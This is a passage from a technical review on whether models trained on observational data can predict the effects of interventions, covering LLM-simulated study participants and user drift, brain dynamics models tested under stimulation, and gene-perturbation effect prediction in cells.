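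Studies that use language models in place of people cost little and are nearly instantaneous. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists other hoped-for benefits, such as longer questionnaires and access to groups that are hard to recruit. Researchers can also give the same persona both versions of the treatment. This appears to improve on a randomised trial, but a persona of a few words leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model's answer depends on everything in the prompt, including the treatment.

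### A price that changes the shopper

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, use grocery purchases to demonstrate the problem. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, whether a customer who sees a product at a stated price buys it. They used 40 products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price, and collected 50 answers per price.

In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model to fill in details that the experiment was supposed to hold fixed, including the price the customer paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. All three rose with the price on the shelf. In real shopping data, a high price often goes with high prices elsewhere in the shop. So a simulated customer who sees an expensive cola has also paid a lot for cola before, and the price may look normal to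 them.

Gui and Toubia then asked a representative sample of 991 Americans the same purchase question, with prices drawn at random. The human demand curve sloped downwards, as economists would expect. The simulated curve was an inverted U, so over part of the range a higher price made a purchase more likely. The simulated curve kept this shape after they dropped the unrealistic price of zero.

They trace the error to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $4" can be read as a request for either P(Y|do(price)) or P(Y|price). Since the two differ, no single answer is right for both, however capable the model is. Training on ordinary text favours the second reading.

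### How user drift biases an effect

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, work out the size of the bias. They write A for the treatment, with A=1 and A=0 for its two versions, and Y for the outcome. X now stands for all the attributes of the person, and L for the few that the persona specifies, such as age and sex. In a randomised trial on people who match L, the average outcome under treatment a is

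E[Y(a)|L] = Σ_x E[Y|A=a, X=x, L] × P(X=x|L).

The first factor is the average response to a of people with attributes x, and the second is how common such people are among those who match L. A coin toss assigns the treatment, so the second factor is the same in both arms of the trial. A language model that has learned the patterns in its training text produces a different average:

E[Y|A=a, L] = Σ_x E[Y|A=a, X=x, L] × P(X=x|A=a, L).

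As with PREDICT, the weights now depend on the treatment, so the model's output reflects the kind of person who usually appears in text alongside that treatment. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated population *user drift*. It differs from persona drift, where a model gradually stops playing its assigned character over a long conversation, which is the subject of *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). Under user drift, the simulated man can remain a 30-year-old throughout, but he may be a serious athlete in one arm of the experiment and rarely exercise in the other.

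Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two health-coaching chatbots, one of which discusses exercise in more technical terms. Suppose the technical coach is better for everyone, but athletes are harder to please, and the technical conversation makes the simulated user more likely to be an athlete.

| | Technical coach (A=1) | General coach (A=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes who are satisfied | 60% | 50% |
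| Other men who are satisfied | 90% | 80% |
| Share of simulated men who are athletes | 70% | 20% |
| All simulated men who are satisfied | 69% | 74% |

The technical coach raises satisfaction by 10 percentage points in both groups, yet the simulated experiment shows a fall of 5 points. To separate the two influences, let μ(a,a′) be the average outcome under treatment a in the population that the model produces under treatment a′. The simulated experiment measures

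τ_obs = μ(1,1) − μ(0,0) = 0.69 − 0.74 = −0.05.

To measure the treatment effect, we need to hold the population fixed. The effect is μ(1,1) − μ(0,1) in the first population and μ(1,0) − μ(0,0) in the second, and Lin and colleagues average the two. Here μ(0,1) is 0.59 and μ(1,0) is 0.84, so the effect is 0.10 in each population. The bias from drift is the average of μ(1,1) − μ(1,0) and μ(0,1) − μ(0,0), which are both −0.15. In general, the treatment effect equals τ_obs minus this bias. The bias can inflate the observed effect, shrink it or, as here, reverse its sign.

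The derivation assumes the model's first factor is correct, so user drift would produce misleading results even if the model perfectly predicted how each kind of person responds.

### Questions the treatment should not affect

Most of a simulated person's attributes never appear in the text, so nobody can observe the drift directly. Lin and colleagues test for it using an idea from epidemiology, the *negative control outcome*, which depends on the same hidden attributes but which the treatment cannot affect in reality. For example, a conversation about a book can't change the reader's race, so if the racial makeup of the simulated readers differs between the two arms, the populations differ.

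They measure the difference with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(Z=z|A=1, L) − P(Z=z|A=0, L)|,

where Z is the answer to the control question and z runs over the possible answers. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If 60% of simulated users are Democrats in one arm and 40% in the other, and the rest are Republicans, it is 0.2. Chance differences keep the measured value above zero in any finite sample, even without drift.

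To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues add attributes to the persona in rounds:

1. Run both arms many times with the current persona. Ask the outcome question and the control questions in separate branches of the conversation, so that no answer can influence another.
2. Average the total variation distance over the personas, and stop if it is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, ask the simulated users in both arms for further attributes, such as their religion. Pool the answers from the two arms and draw one at random for each persona.
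4. Add the drawn attributes to the persona and start again with new conversations, so that both arms now share them.

They tried this in three settings. In a survey, they gave the model a statement for or against making border security a priority, then asked it how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In the other two, the model discussed a book or a film with a recommendation agent instructed to be positive or negative about it. The personas initially specified only age and sex. Most models simulated 100 personas with 30 trials each, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash simulated only 10, with 5 trials each.

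| Setting | Drift at the start | Drift as the persona grew |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration survey | Similar in most models, particularly large in Gemma 3 4B | Fell overall, but rose at first in some models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3 |
| Book recommendation | Varied widely between models | Fell clearly in Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 4B |
| Film recommendation | Very small in GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 4B | Fell clearly in Gemma 4 31B and both versions of Qwen3 |

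In the recommendation settings, the procedure did little to help GPT-OSS 20B. Drift in the survey rose at first, while the researchers were adding income, education, region and marital status, the attributes that typical personas contain. Adding answers to questions about immigration itself then reduced it. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring what a person is like from context. The film results fit this, but Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, drifted most in the survey.

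The estimated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled. That suggests drift had been distorting them, but Lin and colleagues did not check the adjusted effects against a human experiment. The control questions are also imperfect. Reading an argument about immigration might change how a real person answers other political questions, so not every shift in those answers is drift. Questions about race and citizenship are less prone to this problem but also less sensitive to drift. In the book setting, some models' demographic answers barely differed between the arms while the estimated effect was still changing.

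### Adding detail or revealing the experiment

Adding detail to a persona can also introduce error. An analyst adjusts human data for income after people have made their choices, but adding income to a prompt can change the simulated choice. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competing product, their simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less, and never if it cost more. Real shoppers often ignore such comparisons. *Focalism* is psychologists' term for giving too much weight to whatever a question mentions. As Gui and Toubia expanded their personas from 14 attributes to 30, the error in purchase rates first fell and then rose.

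The choice of attributes matters as well as their number. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compares simulated and human changes of opinion after a debate. The simulated changes differed significantly from the human ones unless the prompt included a realistic initial opinion, and demographic details were not a reliable substitute.

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt. Human participants usually don't know what the researchers are varying, because knowing might change their behaviour. But a prompt for a model can state that the price is random, give its range, and add that the customer doesn't know this. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the purchase rate fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large for a quantity between 0 and 1. Every other OpenAI model they tested also improved, by between 1%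 and more than 60%. The new prompt also cast the model as an expert predicting a customer's answer instead of as the customer, so some of the improvement may come from that change of role.

Training on human answers helped much more. Gui and Toubia fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on their survey and tested it on product categories they had left out of the training data. The error was 0.13 with the ordinary prompt and 0.11 when both training and testing used the informed one. Adding observational records of Amazon purchases to the training data raised the error to 0.23 with the ordinary prompt but only to 0.12 with the informed one. The description of the experiment apparently helped the model distinguish the survey answers from the purchase records.

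### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

Researchers often validate simulated participants by checking that their answers resemble human answers, but Hullman and colleagues explain why this isn't enough to show that an estimated treatment effect is accurate. The error in the estimated effect is the average error among treated participants minus the average error among controls. If a model's answers are 10 points too high in both groups, the errors cancel and the estimated effect is right. If the answers are 2 points too high in one group and 2 points too low in the other, they are closer to human answers, but the estimated effect is off by 4 points.

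Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of error in the same simulations. They used a randomised experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate-related interventions, such as information about the scientific consensus, or were in a control group. The outcomes, each on a scale from 0 to 100, were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how much work people did to have trees planted. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated every participant from a profile that included age, education, possessions and political views.

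| | Average error in individual answers (points) | Average error in treatment effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two regression models fitted to human data | 23.0 and 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Language models, profile only | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Language models, with examples from similar people | 22.8 to 25.0 | Higher than with the profile only in 8 of 9 cases |
| Language models, reasoning from values to behaviour | Mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |

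On average, the language models' errors were 1.07 times as large as the regressions' for individual answers, but 2.10 times as large for treatment effects. The regressions had an advantage because they were trained on human answers from this experiment. Someone who checked only the individual answers would barely see that advantage, which shows up in the treatment effects.

The last two rows show that choosing a prompt for its realistic answers can make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared several prompts on 5,093 people from the control group, so treatment effects could not guide the choice. The prompt with six real answers from similar people gave the most realistic answers for all three models, but it made the estimated effects worse in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For the tree-planting task, Claude's effect error rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt that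 asked the model to reason from the person's values and beliefs to behaviour reduced the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations, but it did not consistently score better on realism. Across countries, errors in the answers and errors in the estimated effects were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Two further experiments, with 20,785 people in total, also showed no consistent relationship.

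The largest errors were in simulated behaviour. Belief in climate change hardly predicted human participants' work on the tree-planting task (a correlation of 0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulations, as if people generally acted on their beliefs. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite. The simulated attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but the simulated behaviour showed no consistent pattern. Li and Ji suspect that the models extrapolate behaviour from attitudes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning prompt raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the most accurate effects.

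### Direction, rank and size in newer models

Language models predict which treatments work, and in which direction, better than they predict the size of the effects. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues review, covering 156 psychology and management studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. In another comparison, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 representative US survey experiments, and its predictions correlated with the human effects at 0.81 across the 156 contrasts that the original researchers had hypothesised.

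Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, compared those GPT-4 predictions with a constant prediction of no effect, which does quite well because effects in this field are often small. By a standard test of whether two effects agree to within 0.2 standard deviations, GPT-4 matched the human result on 58 of the 156 contrasts, and the constant prediction matched it on 72. GPT-4's predictions still contained information. They passed on 16 contrasts where zero failed, while a simulation with no response to the treatment would be expected to do so on fewer than two. GPT-4 had ranked the effects well but put them on the wrong scale, so rescaling its predictions with a slope learned from the other studies raised the reduction in squared error, compared with always predicting zero, from 10% to 66%.

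Li and Ji tested models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and they note that newer ones might do better. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 15 social science experiments. The four models correctly predicted the direction of 79% to 83% of the effects, but they predicted the sizes poorly. Ye and colleagues measured effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. By convention, an effect of 0.8 is large. The average error was between 1.25 and 3.90 for the three stronger models and 0.80 for the Qwen model.

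Much of this error probably comes from the standard deviation, which is the divisor in d. Simulated answers vary too little, and training a model to be a helpful assistant tends to concentrate them further on the typical response. A difference of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale gives d = 0.2 if the standard deviation is 1.5, but d = 1 if it is 0.3. Ye and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning the Qwen model on artificial respondents whose answers matched the published averages and standard deviations of 63 other experiments. On the 15 test experiments, the fine-tuned model's error fell to 0.22, and it correctly predicted the direction of 90% of the effects.

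Shao and colleagues instead divided by the human standard deviation when they used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two experiments in which people learned how many others in their country support action on climate change. The simulated effects on what people intended to do were close to the human ones, but the human effects were near zero, so a prediction of no effect would also have been close. In one experiment, the message changed people's beliefs about what others think by 0.35 standard deviations, while the simulated change was 0.07. As in the human data, simulated people who had underestimated public support by more also revised their beliefs by more.

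### Calibrating simulations with human data

Because simulated answers contain some information but have unknown biases, several groups propose combining them with a human sample. Hullman and colleagues describe one such method, *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose a researcher has answers from n people, model predictions for the same people, and predictions for a much larger number N of similar people. The estimated average answer is

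(average human answer) − λ × (average prediction for the n people − average prediction for the N people).

The term in brackets corrects the estimate when the human sample happens to contain people with unusually high or low predicted answers. If every prediction is 10 points too high, the error cancels because it raises both averages equally. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and sets it near zero if the predictions are useless. The same approach works for treatment effects.

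So far, adding model predictions to human responses has brought modest gains. In one study of moral dilemmas, combining 100,000 predicted decisions with 10,000 human ones gave estimates at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have given. In two large social surveys, the gains were up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues argue that better models would help only up to a point, because people often answer the same question differently on different days.

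A more ambitious proposal is to learn from past experiments how simulated answers relate to human ones, and then run new experiments on simulated people alone. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, show that this works under two conditions. The first, surrogacy, is that once we know the simulated answer and the person's recorded attributes, also knowing which treatment the person received doesn't help predict the human answer. The second, comparability, is that simulated and human answers are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the past experiments.

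One test of the idea used 417 experiments from Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines at random. Each experiment compared a headline that was a question with one that was not. Question headlines lowered the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's raw predictions implied a fall of 0.045 points, 39% of the human effect. Calibrating the predictions with two flexible statistical methods gave estimated falls of 0.079 and 0.072 points, which are within sampling error of the human effect but only about two thirds of its size. Averaging ten predictions per headline also helped, because random variation between a model's answers pulls the calibrated estimate towards zero.

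Past experiments can show that surrogacy fails, but not that it will hold for a new treatment. Persson and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in which a new treatment works partly through a mechanism that the simulated answers don't reflect. The calibrated estimate missed the true effect of 0.72 by 0.14. They therefore recommend weighing the cost of a human pilot against the consequences of a wrong decision, and running a larger pilot when the new treatment is less similar to those in the calibration data.

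## Brain models trained on passive recordings and asked about stimulation

Neuroscientists now train large models on recordings of many people's brains, hoping to adapt them to new people using little data from each. REVE, for example, was trained on more than 60,000 hours of electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp. Developers mostly test these models on how well they fill in hidden parts of a recording, forecast the next moments or help with tasks such as classification. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests don't establish whether a model can predict how a brain will respond to stimulation, such as a current from an implanted electrode.

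Many researchers treat forecasting as a step towards simulated experiments. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for recordings from many brain regions, includes activity prediction partly for this reason. In *BrainDyn*, Viswanath, Ketonis and colleagues (2026) forecast EEG and functional MRI recordings from people at rest, but they tested their model's predictions about perturbations only on simulated neurons.

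### Two brains that look the same at rest

A model with one variable is enough to show what passive recordings leave out. Let x be the level of activity in some brain circuit and u the strength of the stimulation, and let x change according to

dx = [−(x³ − x) + b·u]dt + noise.

The input gain b is how strongly this particular circuit responds to stimulation. Without stimulation the circuit has two stable states, at x = −1 and x = 1. Noise makes the activity fluctuate around one of them and occasionally pushes it across to the other.

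If u is zero throughout the recording, then b·u is zero whatever b is. A circuit with b = 0.5 and one with b = 1 therefore produce recordings with the same distribution, and a longer recording doesn't help distinguish them. The supplement example had the same problem because of a confounder, but here it arises without one, because the input never varied.

With a steady input of u = 0.5, the activity can only rest where the bracket is zero, which means x³ − x = b·u. To the left of zero, the maximum of x³ − x is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, at x = −1/√3. If b·u is larger than that, the left-hand stable state no longer exists.

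| | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable states without input | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| b·u when u = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Stable states during the input | −0.84 and 1.11 | 1.19 only |
| Final state after the input stops, starting from −1 and ignoring noise | −1 | 1 |

The same stimulation would switch one patient's circuit into a new state and leave the other's in its original state, and a doctor could not use recordings made without stimulation to tell which patient was which.

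A neural network that takes stimulation u as an input will still give a prediction for u = 0.5. But u was always zero during training, so changing the weights on it could not reduce the error. Those weights stayed close to their random starting values, which therefore determine the predicted effect of stimulation.

Other knowledge can partly fill the gap. García Alanis and colleagues cite a study in which a measure of connectivity at rest helped explain why some brain regions respond more strongly to electrical stimulation than others. The measure is useful for comparing regions, but it doesn't give an individual's input gain.

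Another option is to assume the effect of the input. In *Learning Transferable Policies from Action-free Time Series Through Dynamical Embeddings*, Emonds and Koppe (2026) train controllers on recordings without stimulation. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of the undisturbed dynamics doesn't show how a physical device would change the system's state, so they assume that each action adds directly to the model's internal state. In models fitted to neural and behavioural recordings, their controllers suppressed the predicted movement. These results suggest which changes in neural activity might stop a movement, but not which electrode settings would produce those changes.

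### Perturbational validity

García Alanis and colleagues propose a name for the missing property. A model is *perturbationally valid* if, after limited adaptation to a new person, it gives the right distribution of future activity for a given current state and a given controlled input. In the terms used earlier, it must get an interventional distribution right. They test this at three levels:

- Time-series accuracy is how well the model forecasts activity over a set period.
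- Dynamical-structure similarity is how well it recovers the rules behind the activity, including the stable states, the barrier between them and the way an input changes the motion.
- Perturbational-response similarity is how well it predicts responses to inputs left out of the adaptation data, such as the probability that a pulse of a given strength switches the state.

A model can forecast brain activity well and still get the brain's dynamics wrong. For example, a model fitted to a recording that stays near one stable state may predict that recording accurately but lack a second stable state that the brain has.

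To test the idea, they simulated 80 systems of the kind described above, with varying input gains and differently shaped pairs of stable states. They trained two identical small networks on 60 of the systems, one using passive runs (u = 0) and the other using runs with random pulses. They then froze both networks and, for each of the 20 held-out systems, fitted only three numbers describing that system, using 2 to 100 calibration measurements. About half of these measurements came from stimulated periods, so even the passively trained network had some stimulation data for calibration. The main test was a pulse stronger than any in the calibration data but within the range used for training.

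With two to five measurements, the network trained on pulses was clearly more accurate. In one held-out system that the researchers examined closely, with 20 measurements, the passive network predicted nearly the same motion with the pulse as without it. It still correctly predicted that the system would switch states, but the predicted switch came too late. It also gave a substantial probability of switching for pulses that were too weak to cause a switch. Checking only whether the network predicted a switch after the strong pulse would have missed these errors.

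Pulses push the system into states it rarely visits by itself, and they show how an input changes its motion. To separate these two kinds of information, García Alanis and colleagues trained one network on the states from driven runs, with the input and its effects removed, and another on the states from passive runs, with varied inputs added. The table shows the average errors over five runs when each new system supplied only two measurements.

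| Training data | Error in predicted motion, across a range of inputs | Error in predicted probability of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Wider range of states only | 3.12 | 0.67 |
| Varied inputs only | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.08 |

Varying only the inputs gave a 1.94-fold lower error in predicted motion than widening only the range of states. At this sample size, the two approaches did not clearly differ for the shape of the undisturbed system, which doesn't depend on b.

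A network trained without inputs unsurprisingly fails to predict their effects. Adapting it with a few stimulated measurements from a new system did not fix this, even when the researchers let all its weights change. Training on more of the undisturbed system's states was not a good substitute for varied inputs either.

The simulation was much easier than modeling a real brain. The networks learned from exact, noise-free values of the bracketed term in the equation, and the state was fully visible. Each system had three varying parameters that affected its motion, the same as the number of values fitted per system. Pretraining mattered only when data were scarce. A simple model with the correct form of equation, fitted from scratch to each new system, found both stable states in none of the 20 systems when it had two or three measurements. With eight it was competitive, and with more its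 error approached zero. Nobody has the correct equation for a brain, so this comparison probably makes the simple model look better than it would on brain data. García Alanis and colleagues present their figures as support for a way of testing models, not as an estimate of the benefit in patients.

### When most of the neurons are missing

Neural recordings usually include only a small fraction of a circuit's neurons. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) show in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that a model trained on such recordings can reproduce the recorded activity almost perfectly even if its mechanism is wrong.

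They simulated two circuits that keep a running total of an input. The first is a *line attractor*, in which one pattern of activity re-excites itself just enough to cancel its decay. This gives the circuit a continuous line of stable states, so activity stays wherever the input has moved it. The second is a feedforward chain, in which no pattern sustains itself. It retains an input only because the signal takes time to pass from one stage to the next.

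Qian and colleagues fitted a standard model with five hidden variables to 5% of the neurons in each circuit. The fit was excellent for both, and both fitted models looked like line attractors. To see why, let λ be the strength with which a pattern re-excites itself, and τ the time constant with which a single neuron's activity decays. The pattern then decays with time constant

τ/|1 − λ|,

which is 100τ if λ = 0.99. Every λ in the chain is zero, and its memory lasts for roughly τ times the number of stages. Five variables can't form a long enough chain, so the fitted model produces the long memory with a λ close to 1. Some researchers count a circuit as an approximate line attractor if its longest time constant is more than twice the next longest. In both fitted models it was more than 64 times as long.

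A simple chain of neurons shows where the error enters. Suppose each neuron receives input only from the one before it, and we record only the last d neurons. As the chain grows longer, the fitted connections among the recorded neurons approach the true ones, except that the recorded neuron nearest the unrecorded part of the chain also appears to excite itself with a strength of 1. Its real input comes from an unrecorded neighbour, whose activity in a long chain is very similar to its own. The neighbour is a confounder because it influences the neuron's activity both now and a moment later, and the fitted model represents the resulting correlation as self-excitation.

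Stimulation would reveal the mistake. If we briefly excite that neuron in the real chain, its activity decays with time constant τ while the signal moves on to the next neuron. In the fitted model, self-excitation exactly cancels the decay, so the extra activity persists.

Models fitted to 5% of the neurons recovered genuine line attractors well, so a fitted line attractor could come from either circuit. This matters because researchers have used such fits to propose that line attractors underlie the accumulation of internal drives, including aggression. Modellers often make the problem worse by choosing the smallest number of hidden variables that explains most of the recorded activity, which favours line attractors over long chains. In nonlinear networks, Qian and colleagues also found fitted models with rhythms or stable states that the original circuit lacked. The problem occurred with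 several fitting methods, and adding hidden units to represent the missing neurons did not remove it.

Knowledge of a circuit's wiring can help a model predict how the circuit responds to stimulation. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to a simulated zebrafish, in which one population of neurons depends on input from another. A model without constraints largely failed to capture this input and relied on false connections within the receiving population. It oscillated after a strong perturbation, but the true circuit did not. A model given a map of which connections exist between the two populations, but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of strengths and followed the true response closely.

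Constraints have helped with real neurons too. In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues used light and electrical current to disturb activity in the motor cortex of primates. According to Qian and colleagues, models with unconstrained connections did not readily predict the responses. Models whose connections could support only a few patterns of activity captured how quickly the cortex returned to its usual patterns.

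### Fitting models to stimulation data

If stimulation distinguishes these mechanisms, the obvious step is to include it in the training data. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) work out when this is enough. Their model has a few hidden variables that evolve over time and generate the recorded activity. Stimulating a hidden variable replaces its usual update rule with a value set by the input, plus noise, much as the do-operator does.

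Without stimulation data, such a model can't separate its hidden variables, because it could replace two of them with their sum and difference, rewrite the rules to match, and fit the recording equally well. Stimulation distinguishes the two versions if, for every pair of variables, it sometimes targets one without the other. When stimulation overrides only the first variable, that variable stops depending on its past, but the sum still depends on the past through the second. Tolle and colleagues prove that the variables and their rules can then be identified, except for the variables' order, scale and zero point. The proof assumes that the model class contains the true rules, that the activity can reach every possible state, and that stimulation fully overrides its target. Microstimulation may not fully override its target, though the method still partly worked in simulations where the override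 was incomplete.

The researchers applied linear and nonlinear versions of the model to recordings from a macaque and from a person with epilepsy, both with electrical stimulation. In the macaque, with 685 stimulated and 686 unstimulated trials, the nonlinear model's forecasting advantage was largest on stimulated trials. For the person, they left one stimulation site out of training. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses at that site was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one. The test had only ten trials, and the site was 3.5 millimetres from the nearest one used in training, so the result is weak evidence about distant sites. Both models had also learned from stimulation data, so the comparison measures the benefit of a nonlinear model, not the benefit of training on stimulation.

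Their evidence on stimulation comes from simulations, in which the accuracy of the recovered hidden activity rose from near chance with no interventions to near its maximum with about 600. For the same number of pulses, varying the strength improved accuracy the most, and irregular timing also helped. Typical experiments use a fixed strength and regular timing.

The usual accuracy check, *reconstruction*, would have missed these differences. In this check, the model receives the whole recording, including the response to stimulation, and reproduces it. In the simulations, reconstruction accuracy stayed near its maximum even when the hidden activity was wrong. In a stricter test, the model receives only the starting state and the inputs, then runs by itself. Accuracy on that test closely tracked the accuracy of the hidden activity.

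### Why models of the visual cortex do better

Models of the mouse visual cortex have successfully predicted responses to inputs unlike their training data. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. They froze the main part of the network and fitted the rest to new mice, again using only natural videos. The tests included still images, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and drifting Gabor patches, which are small blurred sets of stripes.

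The shared network made predictions for new mice more accurate on every type of stimulus. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, relative to the highest correlation the neurons' noise allowed. For Gabor patches, the shared network reached a median accuracy above 0.55 with 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, while models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The network also predicted which orientations individual neurons prefer. Among the 11% of neurons most strongly tuned to orientation, the predicted angle differed from the measured one by a median of 4 degrees.

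The main difference from the resting-state models is that the input u, here the video, varied throughout the training data. The experimenters also chose the video, and the mouse's brain had no influence over what came next, so P(response|video) and P(response|do(video)) are the same. These recordings therefore measured causal effects, although neuroscientists often call recording experiments correlational. The new stimuli were a covariate shift, with unfamiliar images but the same relation between image and response. Natural videos also contain many edges and movements, which probably made the artificial patterns less unfamiliar than they look.

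This success doesn't extend to all of the model's inputs. The network also uses the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which the experimenters recorded but did not set. Arousal could affect both pupil size and neural activity, so the model may wrongly predict how neural activity would change if someone dilated the pupil with eye drops. The training data also didn't include direct stimulation of neurons, so the model's accuracy on new images is no evidence that it could predict the effect of stimulating neurons with an electrode.

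Even for images, a model can fail far from its training data, and searching for extreme predictions makes this more likely. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. On the first day they recorded the responses of more than 2,000 neurons in each of five mice to thousands of natural images, and trained a network to predict them. Overnight they chose 150 neurons per mouse and used the network to synthesise the image that it predicted would excite each one most. Over the following days they showed the mice these images and recorded the responses of the same neurons.

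Such a search favours images whose effect the network overestimates. Emonds and Koppe raise the same concern about controllers trained inside a fitted model, which can exploit the model's errors. The synthesised images still worked. They contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, whereas textbook accounts of this brain area would suggest simple stripes. In one mouse, Walker and colleagues compared them with the best alternatives they could find.

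| Alternative image | Neurons (of 150) that responded more to the synthesised image | Significantly more to the synthesised image | Significantly more to the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Gabor patch | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch from 5,000 new natural images | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The full image containing that patch | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The researchers had chosen neurons that responded reliably and that the network already predicted reasonably well, so the results may be worse for other neurons. Walker and colleagues also conclude that predictions like these need experimental checks. Researchers still use the method. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) applies it to find which changes to an image leave a neuron's response the same.

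García Alanis and colleagues recommend a similar check for models of human brains. Researchers would adapt a model to a new person using limited data, then test its predictions for types, strengths or timings of input missing from that data. Useful inputs would include sounds, mental tasks and drugs as well as stimulation through electrodes, as long as the researchers define their timing and dose.

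## Cell models asked about gene edits they have not seen

Unlike the brain recordings, the data on cells grown in a dish include thousands of interventions. Biologists want to know whether a model trained on the effects of some gene edits can predict the effects of others.

Much of the data comes from Perturb-seq experiments. Researchers give each cell in a large population a guide molecule, which directs a CRISPR protein to one chosen gene. Depending on the protein, this turns the gene's activity down (CRISPR interference) or up (CRISPR activation). Control cells receive a guide that targets nothing. The researchers then measure each gene's activity, or *expression*, by counting the RNA molecules that each cell has made from it.

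Cells receive guides largely at random, so the experiment works like a randomised trial with thousands of arms. Comparing edited cells with controls gives an estimate of each edit's treatment effect on every gene measured. Sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell with and without the edit.

Confounding is therefore a smaller problem here than in hospital records, but coverage is a large one. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs, and the same edit can have different effects in different kinds of cell. To predict the effect of an untested edit, a model needs some link between it and the tested ones. A model given only the gene's name learns no such link and can do little better than guess the average effect. Most models therefore use a description of each gene, such as its known functions or the genes that tend to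 be active alongside it, and assume that editing similar genes has similar effects. Predicting the effect of editing a new pair also requires an assumption about how the two genes' effects combine.

### Adding up two effects

Simple versions of these assumptions are hard to beat, as Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) showed in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which are large networks trained on expression data from millions of cells and then adapted to particular tasks: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The last three were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a linear layer to produce the predictions. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were built for perturbation data.

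The test on pairs used an experiment that activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562 cells, a human leukaemia line. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted expression for the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits and compared the models with two baselines. The "no change" baseline predicts the same expression as in control cells. The additive baseline adds the two single-gene effects:

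ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_0,

where y_A and y_B are the average expression after editing A or B alone, and y_0 is the average in controls. Expression is on a logarithmic scale, so if each edit alone doubles a gene's activity, the baseline predicts that the pair quadruples it.

Here is an example with invented numbers for three measured genes.

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
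| Controls, and the "no change" prediction | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.91 |
| Only A edited | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 | |
| Only B edited | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | |
| Additive prediction for the pair | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Measured after editing both | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | |

The error is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between prediction and measurement. For the additive prediction, it is √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0²) = 0.50. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues calculated it over the 1,000 genes most highly expressed in controls. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which used no data on pairs.

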